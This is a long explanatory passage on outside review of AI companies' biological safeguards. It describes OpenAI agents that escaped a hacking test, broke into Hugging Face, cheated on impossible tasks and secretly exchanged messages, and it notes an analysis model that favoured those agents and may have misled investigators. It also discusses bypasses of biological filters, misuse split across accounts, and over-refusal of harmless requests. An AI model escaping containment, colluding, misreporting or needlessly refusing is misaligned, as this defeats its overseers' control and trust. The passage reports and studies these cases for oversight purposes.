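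The security agencies have since gained influence. By late August the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had a key role in the government's voluntary testing programme and wanted access to "all" AI models. Its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The NSA has many cleared staff who can read secret criteria, but if it does not name the participants, the public cannot tell whose filters the government has tested.

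## Outside investigators and auditors inside AI companies

In the summer of 2026, while the White House was stopping CAISI from publishing its assessments, a few private researchers worked inside AI companies and published what they found. Their most detailed report followed a July incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

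On 26 August two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, published an account of how the agents had behaved. METR tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood studies how to control AI systems that may not do what people want. The investigation is a useful test of how much an AI company will show outsiders, even though it did not involve biology, because OpenAI had something embarrassing to explain.

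### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI chose the investigators, asking METR and Redwood for the analysis, but limited them to events between 7 and 13 July (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms in unusual detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They agreed on seven questions with OpenAI on 29 July. OpenAI first planned to have them on its premises for two days, then invited them back twice, for six days in all.

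The questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid it and whether they worked together. OpenAI added a question about whether the hacking test itself had contributed. This was a fair question, though the answer could move some of the blame from OpenAI's models to the test. An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the targets were impossible to break by the permitted method, which drove the agents to look for ways to cheat.

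The agreement left out whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had got into its systems, and the quality of its own investigation and repair plans. It also left out how training had produced the behavior and whether similar incidents had happened before. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) relays a finding by a scientific panel set up by the United Nations that OpenAI's engineers had seen some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until July. The investigators could not pursue that finding because it concerned OpenAI's conduct and fell outside the agreed dates. A company could similarly limit a review of a biological filter to whether it blocks what the policy requires, leaving out whether the policy is right.

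Within those limits, the investigators saw a great deal. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the agents' private reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had set up. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

At first they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, found by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. To check whether this set was complete, Wijk and colleagues took 100 random messages from the board, looked for the transcript each one came from, and concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity. Reviewers of a hazard boundary could likewise check whether a random sample from one set of a company's records appears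 in another, so that they don't have to trust the company's selection.

The investigators could not query the main model, an unreleased research system that ran about 95 per cent of the agents. OpenAI had shut it down and said that its own researchers could not use it either. Wijk and colleagues could therefore read what the model had done but could not test what it would have done under slightly different instructions. A reviewer who had only a log of a filter's past refusals would face a similar limit, since the log does not show how the filter would treat new questions.

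The three investigators also had far more material than they could get through in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had run the remaining 5 per cent or so of the agents. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and its analysis often favoured the agents it was reading about. They could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately.

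METR took no fee, in line with its usual policy, but OpenAI provided free use of its model, which the investigators valued at about $400,000. That is nearly the average cost of a JASON report, so an investigator who refuses payment may still need the company's help to do the work.

### What OpenAI could cut

OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work. It could remove any other nonpublic information from the report. It also commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response.

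The investigators protected themselves with a short statement at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. One noted omission is the details of how OpenAI had trained and used the main model, which the company withheld as intellectual property. Such a statement reveals no secrets, and readers of JASON's plutonium summary would have found one useful. But it covers only what mattered to the investigators' conclusions, and the seven questions had already limited those.

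On the forum LessWrong, one reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* argued that it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", because OpenAI could edit it and could refuse access next time. The same reader thought the investigators had done a great job and blamed the company for the terms. Another reader pointed out that OpenAI had let the investigators return twice when their first data proved inadequate.

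The complaint about the contents goes too far, because a company with full control of the text would probably have cut the finding that about 1,200 agents, which it had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The complaint about access is harder to answer, because METR has no legal right to enter OpenAI's offices, and an investigator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to avoid offending the company. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents routinely and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's own investigation.

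OpenAI published its own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on the same day. The report says that OpenAI hired CrowdStrike, a security firm, to help validate key findings, and that the work by METR and Redwood informed its analysis. Wijk and colleagues had not seen the report before publication and did not check its claims, so the mention of their work does not mean that METR and Redwood endorsed OpenAI's account.

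### Outside review of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has given outsiders a more regular role. It publishes Risk Reports, which describe what its models could do, what protects against misuse and how much danger the company thinks remains. METR has reviewed several of its risk assessments.

The first was a 2025 trial on sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model might take on its own initiative. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers received both the full text and a redacted version, and Anthropic asked them to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. The public therefore had the opinion of someone outside the company who had read the missing passages. In March 2026, METR again worked from the full text when it reviewed a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and found the evidence generally clear (METR, 2026).

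METR was more critical of Anthropic's February 2026 report, which argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* says, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic then planned changes, and METR published both its original review and an updated one that took them into account. METR promised a further review if the final text differed in a way that affected its opinions. Readers can compare the two reviews to see what the criticism changed. The weapons laboratories also changed their research in response to JASON before 2006, but they did so in secret.

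None of these three METR reviews dealt with biological weapons. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* mentions a SecureBio report on one of Anthropic's Risk Reports, but finds no disclosed outside review of Anthropic's later decision about chemical and biological risk from Mythos 5.1. It urges the company to commission independent risk assessments and to work with outsiders on new tests of whether a model could replace expert weapon-makers.

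Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective in July, sets out how a full outside review should work. The company picks the reviewers in consultation with its board and with the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or live with anyone who works there, and they should not depend entirely on AI companies for their income. The policy does not specify who pays them.

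The reviewers receive the Risk Report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment publicly. Anthropic may remove passages from their copy only to obey the law or preserve its legal rights, not merely because the material is sensitive. The reviewers may not reveal confidential information, but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about Anthropic. These terms are better than those OpenAI gave METR and Redwood, and much better than JASON's, because JASON's sponsor owns its report.

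However, Anthropic has to arrange such a review only if the report covers a model that can automate AI research to a specified degree and the public version leaves out so much that an outside researcher could not judge the conclusions. Officers of the company or the Trust decide whether the second condition is met. A Risk Report could therefore describe a model that is dangerous in biology, with most of the biology redacted, and still not require an outside review. If a review did take place, at least one reviewer would see the biological section, including its description of the safeguards and how well they work. But under the policy, nobody outside the company has a right to read the criteria behind a filter.

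In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request a review at any time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the Trust had not used this power for the company's latest Risk Report, published in August. The event in the headline is a clear case of a company not applying a boundary as written. Anthropic disclosed it voluntarily, partly to encourage other developers to look for similar failures.

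Another change would have been a better one for an outside biologist to review. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" people who might make such weapons. It now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic believes its models may give significant help but do not meet the new threshold. Under the policy, a model that crosses the threshold must have safeguards over a wider range of uses, though the threshold is not a hazard boundary. The new wording may well describe the danger more precisely, but it also spares Anthropic from widening its filters for now, which is a good reason for an outsider to review it.

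In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi praised Anthropic for voluntarily disclosing alarming facts in its 186-page August report. He was moderately reassured, presuming that the company was not silently leaving out the worst. An outside reviewer with the full text could check whether it was. Secrecy is a weak argument against such a review, because Anthropic promises to show the complete report to at least 200 of its own employees.

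### Who tests biological safeguards

SecureBio comes closest to being a private reviewer of biological boundaries. It has tested several OpenAI models before their release, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment* says that SecureBio asks for both the model as the public will get it and a version without safety filters. Comparing the two shows what the safeguards block. SecureBio charges some companies for the cost of testing and takes no money from others, and it discloses which companies pay.

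A developer can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information from its public report, but not an unfavorable result. SecureBio decides for itself which hazardous biology to withhold, guided by the set of BioTIER questions that models should refuse or by consultation with outside experts. It then says whether the omission affects its conclusions. It also keeps some test questions secret from everyone, so it can notice if a model does suspiciously well on questions its developer may have seen.

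These rules handle the different reasons for secrecy sensibly, because the company can protect its trade secrets while the biologists decide what is too dangerous to publish. SecureBio can find out where a filter stops a conversation, but the rules do not give it the company's criteria, so it may not learn why the developer put the line there. It would also be a poor judge of a boundary that a developer had copied from BioTIER, which SecureBio helped to create.

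*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting such tests, recommends that a developer leave dangerous details out of its public report, show them to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and publish a statement from that party. It also recommends that developers state which safeguards were active during a test and report notable disagreements about the results. The standard covers whether a test is clearly reported, so a company could meet it and still have drawn its hazard boundary in the wrong place.

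The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, could provide that kind of statement. Taxpayers fund it and it chooses its own staff, but it tests companies' safeguards by agreement, so a developer can decline. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that it had given the institute prototypes of its biological safeguards, some internal policy guidance, and models without the usual restrictions. The institute's testers could also read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. They reported more than a dozen weaknesses.

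Among published accounts, the testers' access to the policy guidance comes closest to an outside body reading a company's biological hazard boundary. They used the guidance to find ways past the safeguards, as CAISI's testers did at Anthropic, rather than to judge whether OpenAI was blocking the right things. A virologist on the team could have used the same documents to examine that question.

The institute publishes general results. In December 2025 it reported that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested. For biological misuse, this took about ten minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. From this comparison, the public can learn that the defences improved without learning how to beat them. The comparison doesn't show how many harmless questions the stronger defences blocked.

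### Evaluators with employee-level access

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same step. It is unclear how far either company had got by December in choosing evaluators, paying them or agreeing what they could publish.

Unlike a summer panel, an evaluator with permanent access could repeat a test whenever the filter changed. It would also not need a new agreement after each incident, whereas METR and Redwood did.

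The promise of "employee-level" access is vague, however. Anthropic shows complete Risk Reports to some employees and slightly redacted ones to the rest. A company may well let only a small team read its biological criteria, so an evaluator with an ordinary employee's access might never see them. The evaluator would also need a clearance to learn the classified reasons behind Anthropic's nuclear filter.

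Rosenbacke and colleagues ask whether outside checkers are independent of the company even when they work inside its building, and what they can do when they disagree. They write that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. For a hazard boundary, the right to publish a disagreement may be enough at first. An evaluator who could stop a release would be partly responsible for the decision, and the next evaluator would then have to review that evaluator's part in it as well.

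### Audit laws and the White House accord

A company that pledges access decides for itself what access means, but a law can define it. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. No audit has yet shown how much access a company must give the auditor or how much of the result it can withhold from the public.

Much will depend on what the auditors have to check. Anthropic already promises a yearly outside review of whether it has followed its own procedures, but not of whether those procedures work. An Illinois auditor with a similar task might discover from logs and settings that a company had left its biological filter off for some users. That check would not require reading the filter's criteria, so the auditor could not say whether the filter blocked the right questions when it was on.

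Two California bills focus more on who does the checking. SB 813, as its backers proposed it in 2025, would let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers that chose to take part. AB 1405, as proposed the same year, would require AI auditors to register with the state and give the public a way to report their misconduct. A public register would answer one objection to JASON, that outsiders cannot look up its members' names. But neither certification nor registration by itself entitles anyone to read a confidential hazard boundary or obliges a company to publish an account of it.

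A state could require a developer to show an auditor its trade secrets, which probably include most of a biological filter, but it could not require the developer to reveal classified criteria. A state audit of a nuclear filter could therefore cover only the company's part of the work unless NNSA agreed to help.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary White House accord that calls for internal controls and an external auditor. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, so the auditor has no legal right to see a company's hazard criteria. As with any hired auditor's report, the public could not obtain the report through a records request if it stayed with the company.

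## How a cleared group could review a biological hazard boundary

Nobody has published a complete procedure for letting cleared scientists review an AI developer's rules on dangerous biology. The procedure below was put together for this reference. Some parts come from published proposals, which are credited by author, and the rest are meant to address problems in the earlier cases.

A hypothetical developer has a written policy on biology, a classifier that screens conversations and a list of topics it has removed from its training data. Officials helped with the policy, so a few of the reasons behind it are classified. A health agency agrees to sponsor a review.

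### Getting access to both kinds of secret

The agency, the developer and the organisation that manages the reviewers would sign a single agreement before the reviewers read anything. It would list the documents and logs the reviewers can see and the staff they can talk to, and let them ask for more as they learn what exists. If the agency or the developer later withdrew access, the reviewers would be free to announce it.

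Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, borrow an arrangement from company mergers, in which a small "clean team" studies a firm's secrets in an isolated room or computer system. They also want to stop the developer from watching the tests, so that it can't tune its model to pass them. Privacy law is an obstacle because the reviewers will read real conversations. The developer could remove names and other identifying details, as long as the reviewers choose which conversations to read.

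Biologists also need legal advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that researchers who study how AI helps with weapons development may inadvertently break national security laws or the treaty against biological weapons. The reviewers would therefore judge existing text and do no laboratory work.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) suggests pairing AI safety institutes with intelligence and biosecurity agencies. The agencies would contribute classified data, and the institutes would turn the sensitive findings into guidance they could share internationally. This would solve much of the access problem, but an institute that depends on a security agency for its data may hesitate to criticise that agency's rules.

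The American institute is less independent than it once was. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at CAISI, now called CAISSI, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

Özcan and colleagues also suggest building scientific boards into the institutes, modeled on the board that advises the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons on how advances in chemistry might affect its treaty. Such a board follows a whole field, so it would need a separate mandate to inspect one company's filter.

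Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, addresses a similar problem with AI models that are good at hacking. Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the NSA both sets the classified standard for these models and decides which ones meet it. Liu wants federally funded research centres to assess the models, because the centres' agreements with the government keep them from relying on developers' money. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision.

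A centre of this kind could host a biological review because it already has secure rooms and cleared staff. It would be independent of the developers but not of the government, which pays for it.

### Choosing the reviewers

Nine people would probably be enough. Four would be biologists who between them know viruses, bacteria and toxins. The others would be a specialist in outbreak monitoring, a scientist from an ordinary hospital laboratory, two machine-learning engineers and a statistician. The hospital scientist would be there because people used to thinking about weapons may not notice when a filter blocks routine work.

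The group would choose its own members, as JASON does, but unlike JASON it would publish their names. Brundage and colleagues would bar anyone who leads an audit from owning shares in the audited company, and would require the other auditors to disclose any shares they own. A recent employee could still help with a narrow technical task.

Navaie has written a procedure for deciding which parts of a safety study are too dangerous to publish. A committee made up of the study's lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and at least one outside expert makes the decision, and every member signs it by name. Including the lead researcher makes sense for a scientific paper, but the equivalent here would be the person who designed the filter, who should answer the panel's questions but not vote.

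### Reading the criteria

Navaie's committee has to complete a five-part form for everything it withholds. The same form would work for each topic in a hazard boundary:

- who could misuse the information, how, and on what scale
- how plausible the misuse is, and how much harm it would do
- whether a milder measure would be enough, such as access for verified users
- how much the developer will disclose, and to whom
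- when, or under what conditions, the developer will reconsider

Navaie treats a missing answer as a reason to reject the restriction. This makes the developer justify old entries that nobody remembers adding, but it would be reckless to unblock a dangerous topic because of bad paperwork. Before recommending a change, the panel could give the developer a month to fill any gaps.

The panel would first read the criteria, except for three of its four biologists, and two or three members with the right clearances would also read the classified reasons. The three biologists would wait because they would later judge sampled requests, and someone who has just read the developer's rules is likely to apply them without asking whether they are right.

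To check the training-data filter, the panel would randomly sample removed and retained documents. It could compare the developer's choices with the five levels of pathogen data that Bloomfield and colleagues have proposed, a standard the developer did not write.

### Judging requests blind

The statistician would draw refusals and answers at random from the developer's logs. Finding the refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I cannot" would leave out many that are worded indirectly. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a study of biosecurity risks in 32 models, such a search found only 53 of 94 refusals, mostly for this reason.

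The answers should come from near the line, where mistakes are most likely. One way to find them is to take conversations that the classifier scored just below its blocking threshold. The statistician should add some that it scored as perfectly safe, in case it is badly wrong about a whole subject.

Two biologists would then separately decide whether a model should answer each request if it came from an anonymous user. They would see the requests in random order, without knowing which ones the model had refused. Afterwards they would read the model's answers and decide whether any provided dangerous help.

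### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented, apart from those attributed to a named study.

The statistician draws a random sample of 400 refusals from one month, and the reviewers judge 60 of the requests, or 15 per cent, harmless. Another sample would have given a slightly different share. The 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share judged harmless and n is the sample size. Here that is 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85/400), or about 3.5 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 11.5 to 18.5 per cent.

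The 15 per cent figure is the share of refusals that were mistaken, not the share of harmless requests that the model refused. If the model refused 20,000 requests that month, about 3,000 of them were harmless. If it also answered 997,000 harmless requests, it refused only 0.3 per cent of all the harmless ones. A critic could correctly quote 15 per cent and the developer 0.3 per cent, so the public summary should give both figures.

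The statistician also draws 300 answers from near the line, and the reviewers judge none of them dangerous. The true rate may still be above zero. If a share p of such answers were dangerous, the chance of drawing 300 safe ones would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 1 per cent, so the upper bound on the rate is about 1 per cent. When a sample contains no dangerous answers, dividing three by the sample size approximates this bound.

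Navaie applied a slightly more cautious formula to the ten alignment papers that lacked independent verification and got an upper bound of 27.8 per cent. For zero out of 300, the same formula gives 1.3 per cent.

Now suppose the two biologists agreed on 85 per cent of the 400 refusals. This sounds reassuring, but people who both consider most refusals justified will often agree by luck. If each had called 60 refusals harmless and picked them at random, they would still have agreed on about 74.5 per cent of cases (0.15² + 0.85²). Cohen's kappa is a standard measure that subtracts this chance agreement:

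κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.41

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The 0.41 here is mediocre because the two biologists agreed on only 30 of the 60 refusals that each called harmless. A third biologist judged the 60 they disagreed about and found half of them harmless, bringing the final total to 60.

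The panel would have reported 7.5 per cent if it had required both biologists to agree, and 22.5 per cent if one vote had been enough. That difference is larger than the margin of error, so the panel has to choose its rule before it sees the results, and publish the rule.

Real studies have the same problem. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of AI models used for counselling, an automated grader agreed with human judges on 78 to 87 per cent of dialogues, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. The two people who labelled 200 responses for *A Blind Spot in Alignment* did much better, with 90.5 per cent agreement and a kappa of 0.81. But they only had to decide whether a model had refused, which is easier than deciding whether it should have refused.

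Overblocking may also be harder to judge than danger. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) compared an automated judge's decisions with the researchers' own on deliberately difficult cases. The two agreed on 91 per cent of cases about unsafe answers, but on only 79 per cent of cases about harmless requests that a model had refused. The corresponding kappas were 0.82 and 0.58, assuming chance agreement of 50 per cent. The samples were small, at 80 and 104 responses.

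Kappa has a margin of error too. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares expert rankings of AI security risks with real incidents and reports a kappa of 0.20, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.57. Because that interval includes zero, the agreement could be pure chance. In the invented example the interval is roughly 0.27 to 0.55, so the biologists agreed more than they would have by chance, though not by a comfortable margin.

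Kappa cannot be calculated for the 300 answers because both biologists judged every one safe. Observed and chance agreement are both 100 per cent, so the formula divides zero by zero. Inattentive reviewers could have produced the same result as careful ones. The statistician should therefore mix about 20 answers that other experts already consider dangerous into the 300 without identifying them. If the biologists miss five of those, nobody should trust their finding that none of the original 300 is dangerous.

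### What the samples miss

Random samples measure common mistakes well but are very bad at finding rare catastrophic ones. If the model gives a million answers near the line each year, an upper bound of 1 per cent on the rate of dangerous answers is consistent with 10,000 of them. If only five of the million would really help someone start a pandemic, a sample of 300 has about a 0.15 per cent chance of including any of those five.

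Larger samples don't solve this. To bring the upper bound down to one in 100,000, the reviewers would have to read about 300,000 answers and find nothing dangerous. At five minutes each, that would take one person about 14 years of full-time work. Navaie argues more generally that no finite set of tests can establish how often a capable model fails, because people can ask it an effectively unlimited range of things.

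The panel therefore has to search deliberately for the worst answers. *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (2025) proposes that leading biologists who privately worry about a particular threat should test new models in an environment that a trusted third party has certified as secure. It also suggests having some AI models question the new model exhaustively while "spotter" models, each trained by biologists to recognise one secret threat, search the transcripts.

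Cleared biologists are well suited to reviewing the boundary because they may know of threats that they can't describe to the developer. A model built to spot those threats would need as much protection as the secret information, since anyone who stole it could probably work out what it detects. Deliberate searches can find examples but can't measure how common they are, so the panel should report those results separately from the random samples.

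Some dangers don't appear in any single answer. Brundage and colleagues note that users have split harmful projects into innocent-looking pieces across several accounts. The statistician could sample whole accounts as well as single requests, and look for links between accounts. Marshall and colleagues warn that people can also combine answers from models with different boundaries. A review of one developer would miss this unless the panel put the same questions to competitors' models.

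The reviewers may also misjudge how much an answer would help in practice, and an alarming answer may be less useful than it looks. Marshall and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which models from mid-2025 gave beginners no statistically significant overall advantage in virology laboratory work, though many participants in both groups failed to finish. Because of the legal limits, researchers often have to test harmless substitute tasks, so the panel's verdicts would remain expert opinion.

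### The report, the reply and the public summary

If the reviewers found a serious gap in the filter, they would tell the developer the same day. Everything else would go into a private report to the developer's board and the sponsoring agency. Examples of dangerous answers would be in a separate annex for the few people who have to fix them.

The developer and the agency would then have 30 days to reply. Brundage and colleagues would let a company correct factual errors and add evidence but not influence the conclusions, and would keep its response on record. An agency that wrote some of the criteria should have the same rights and limits.

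The original agreement would set a date for publishing the public summary, such as 120 days after the reviewers first get access, or sooner if a new model is due for release. The government would insist on checking the summary for classified information, but would have to finish by that date. NNSA had no such deadline when it blacked out JASON's plutonium summary.

The summary would give:

- the panel's questions, what material it saw and for how long
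- the results, including sample sizes, margins of error and how often the reviewers agreed
- any split vote, with both sides' reasons, as the biosecurity board published in 2012
- what kinds of material the panel left out, and why
- the version of the model and filter it tested
- the replies from the developer and the agency

McCaslin and colleagues already want developers to publish the agreement between graders and the uncertainty of their results, so developers would have little reason to call this information dangerous.

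People would still disagree about what to leave out. Navaie lets people challenge a restriction before a new committee, at least half of whose members took no part in the first decision. A cleared panel could use the same rule to let a developer challenge a sentence it considers dangerous, or an outsider challenge a deletion. If a dispute remained unresolved at the deadline, the panel would publish the summary without the disputed sentence and mention the dispute.

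The summary also needs expiry conditions. Brundage and colleagues point out that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks if the system changes. They want audit conclusions to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. For a hazard boundary, the conclusions would lapse after a new classifier, a new model or a major change in who can get verified access.

### Who pays, and who could end the review

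Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a thorough audit lasting several months would cost $1 million or more. One million dollars is about twice the average cost of a JASON study. The table compares five ways to pay for such reviews every year. The comparison and timings are this reference's own estimates.

| Source of money | Who could end the review | How fast |
|---|---|---|
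| One agency | The official who controls the budget | Weeks |
| Several sponsors | The office that holds a shared contract, or all the sponsors together | Weeks with a shared contract, a year or more with separate ones |
| Levy on developers | The largest payers if it is voluntary, the legislature if it is compulsory | By the next payment, or as long as it takes to change the law |
| Multi-year appropriation | Congress, or officials who delay the money | Months, or at the end of the term |
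| Endowment | The trustees | Years |

Funding from a single agency is the easiest kind to arrange, but also the easiest to lose. The agency can also keep paying while stopping the useful part of the work. CAISI still receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to Independent en Español's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, which relays the Associated Press. But it has no permanent leader and no longer publishes its research. Some people quoted in the article hope that moving closer to the White House will bring the centre more money and attention, which may happen but would not make it more independent.

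Having several sponsors helps only if each has its own contract, because a shared contract can fail for all of them at once, as JASON's did in 2019.

A levy would make the companies that create the risk pay for checking it. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a federal clearinghouse that would collect an opt-in fee from the industry and assign auditors to companies. A developer could no longer pick a friendly auditor, but it could stop paying after a bad review. With so few leading developers, losing one might ruin the budget. Garcia and Siegel Singh also argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, which could be a problem for their own clearinghouse too.

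A multi-year appropriation would protect the review's funding through several budget cycles. Congress could still cancel the money, and the Impoundment Control Act of 1974 lets a president who requests a cancellation withhold the money for 45 days of congressional session while Congress considers the request.

An endowment would be the hardest funding to cut off. If it could spend 4 per cent a year, a $1 million annual review would need an endowment of $25 million. An organisation as large as JASON, at about $9 million a year, would need $225 million. Many of the people most able to give that much for AI safety became rich from AI companies, so the trustees would need strict rules about donors.

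The best arrangement is probably an appropriation of at least five years for staff and secure rooms, plus a compulsory levy to pay for individual reviews. But none of these designs guarantees access. Even if the review had decades of funding, a developer could close its logs or officials could suspend a clearance at any time. Only a law requiring developers to provide access could fully solve the first problem.

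### Objections and replies

Governments control the clearances, so officials could remove an inconvenient reviewer by revoking their clearance. The damage would be limited in a biological review, because most of the material is company secrets and published science. If the two or three members who read the classified reasons lost their clearances, the others could finish the work and report what had happened. They could not do so if the government were reviewing its own boundary and most of the file were classified.

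**The experts consult for AI companies.** Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety assessments of leading AI models, so banning all industry ties would exclude too many of them. Independence matters most for the panel members who judge the requests, and they can be biologists who have never worked on AI. Engineers with industry ties could still advise without voting.

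JASON's summer studies are too slow to keep up with new models, but some parts of a boundary change more slowly than the models do. Brundage and colleagues propose reviewing slow-moving matters once or twice a year, checking major changes when they happen and monitoring the fastest-changing parts automatically. The panel could review the criteria every summer and leave a secret set of test questions with a permanent team, which would repeat the test after every model update. The team would recall the panel if the results moved outside limits the panel had set.

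Physicists may not know enough biology, which is a good reason not to give the job to JASON as it stands. But another group, with biologists in the majority, could use JASON's methods of choosing its own members and questioning officials. The hidden test answers would also show whether the reviewers could recognise dangerous biology.

The objection that foreigners have no reason to trust a US panel has become stronger. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* relays a Politico report that the White House asked both companies in September 2026 not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until US authorities had tested them. Earlier that month, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without giving any organisation outside the United States access.

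Other countries could set up their own panels, use the same public method and compare the unclassified results. Brundage and colleagues expect the most demanding audits to need representatives from several countries, some with security clearances. Biology is a better starting point than nuclear weapons because less of it is classified. A Chinese developer would still be unlikely to open its logs to Americans, and a US panel could test only what that developer had released.

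Nine more readers add some risk of a leak, though many of the developer's employees may already have seen the same material. The panel can reduce the risk by reading on the developer's premises, keeping no copies and dividing the file so that few members see all of it. The annex of dangerous answers should get the most protection, because it would help someone making a weapon more than the criteria would. If the developer showed that a particular topic was too risky to share even with these precautions, the panel could leave it out and say so in the summary.

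The panel could only advise, so a developer could ignore its findings. But the developer would have to publish its reply next to the finding it rejected, where people with power over the developer could read both. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI systems, particularly for health and defence. They also want auditors to draw unfavorable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. If a health department read that 15 per cent of a model's biology refusals were mistaken, it could make its next contract depend on a lower figure.
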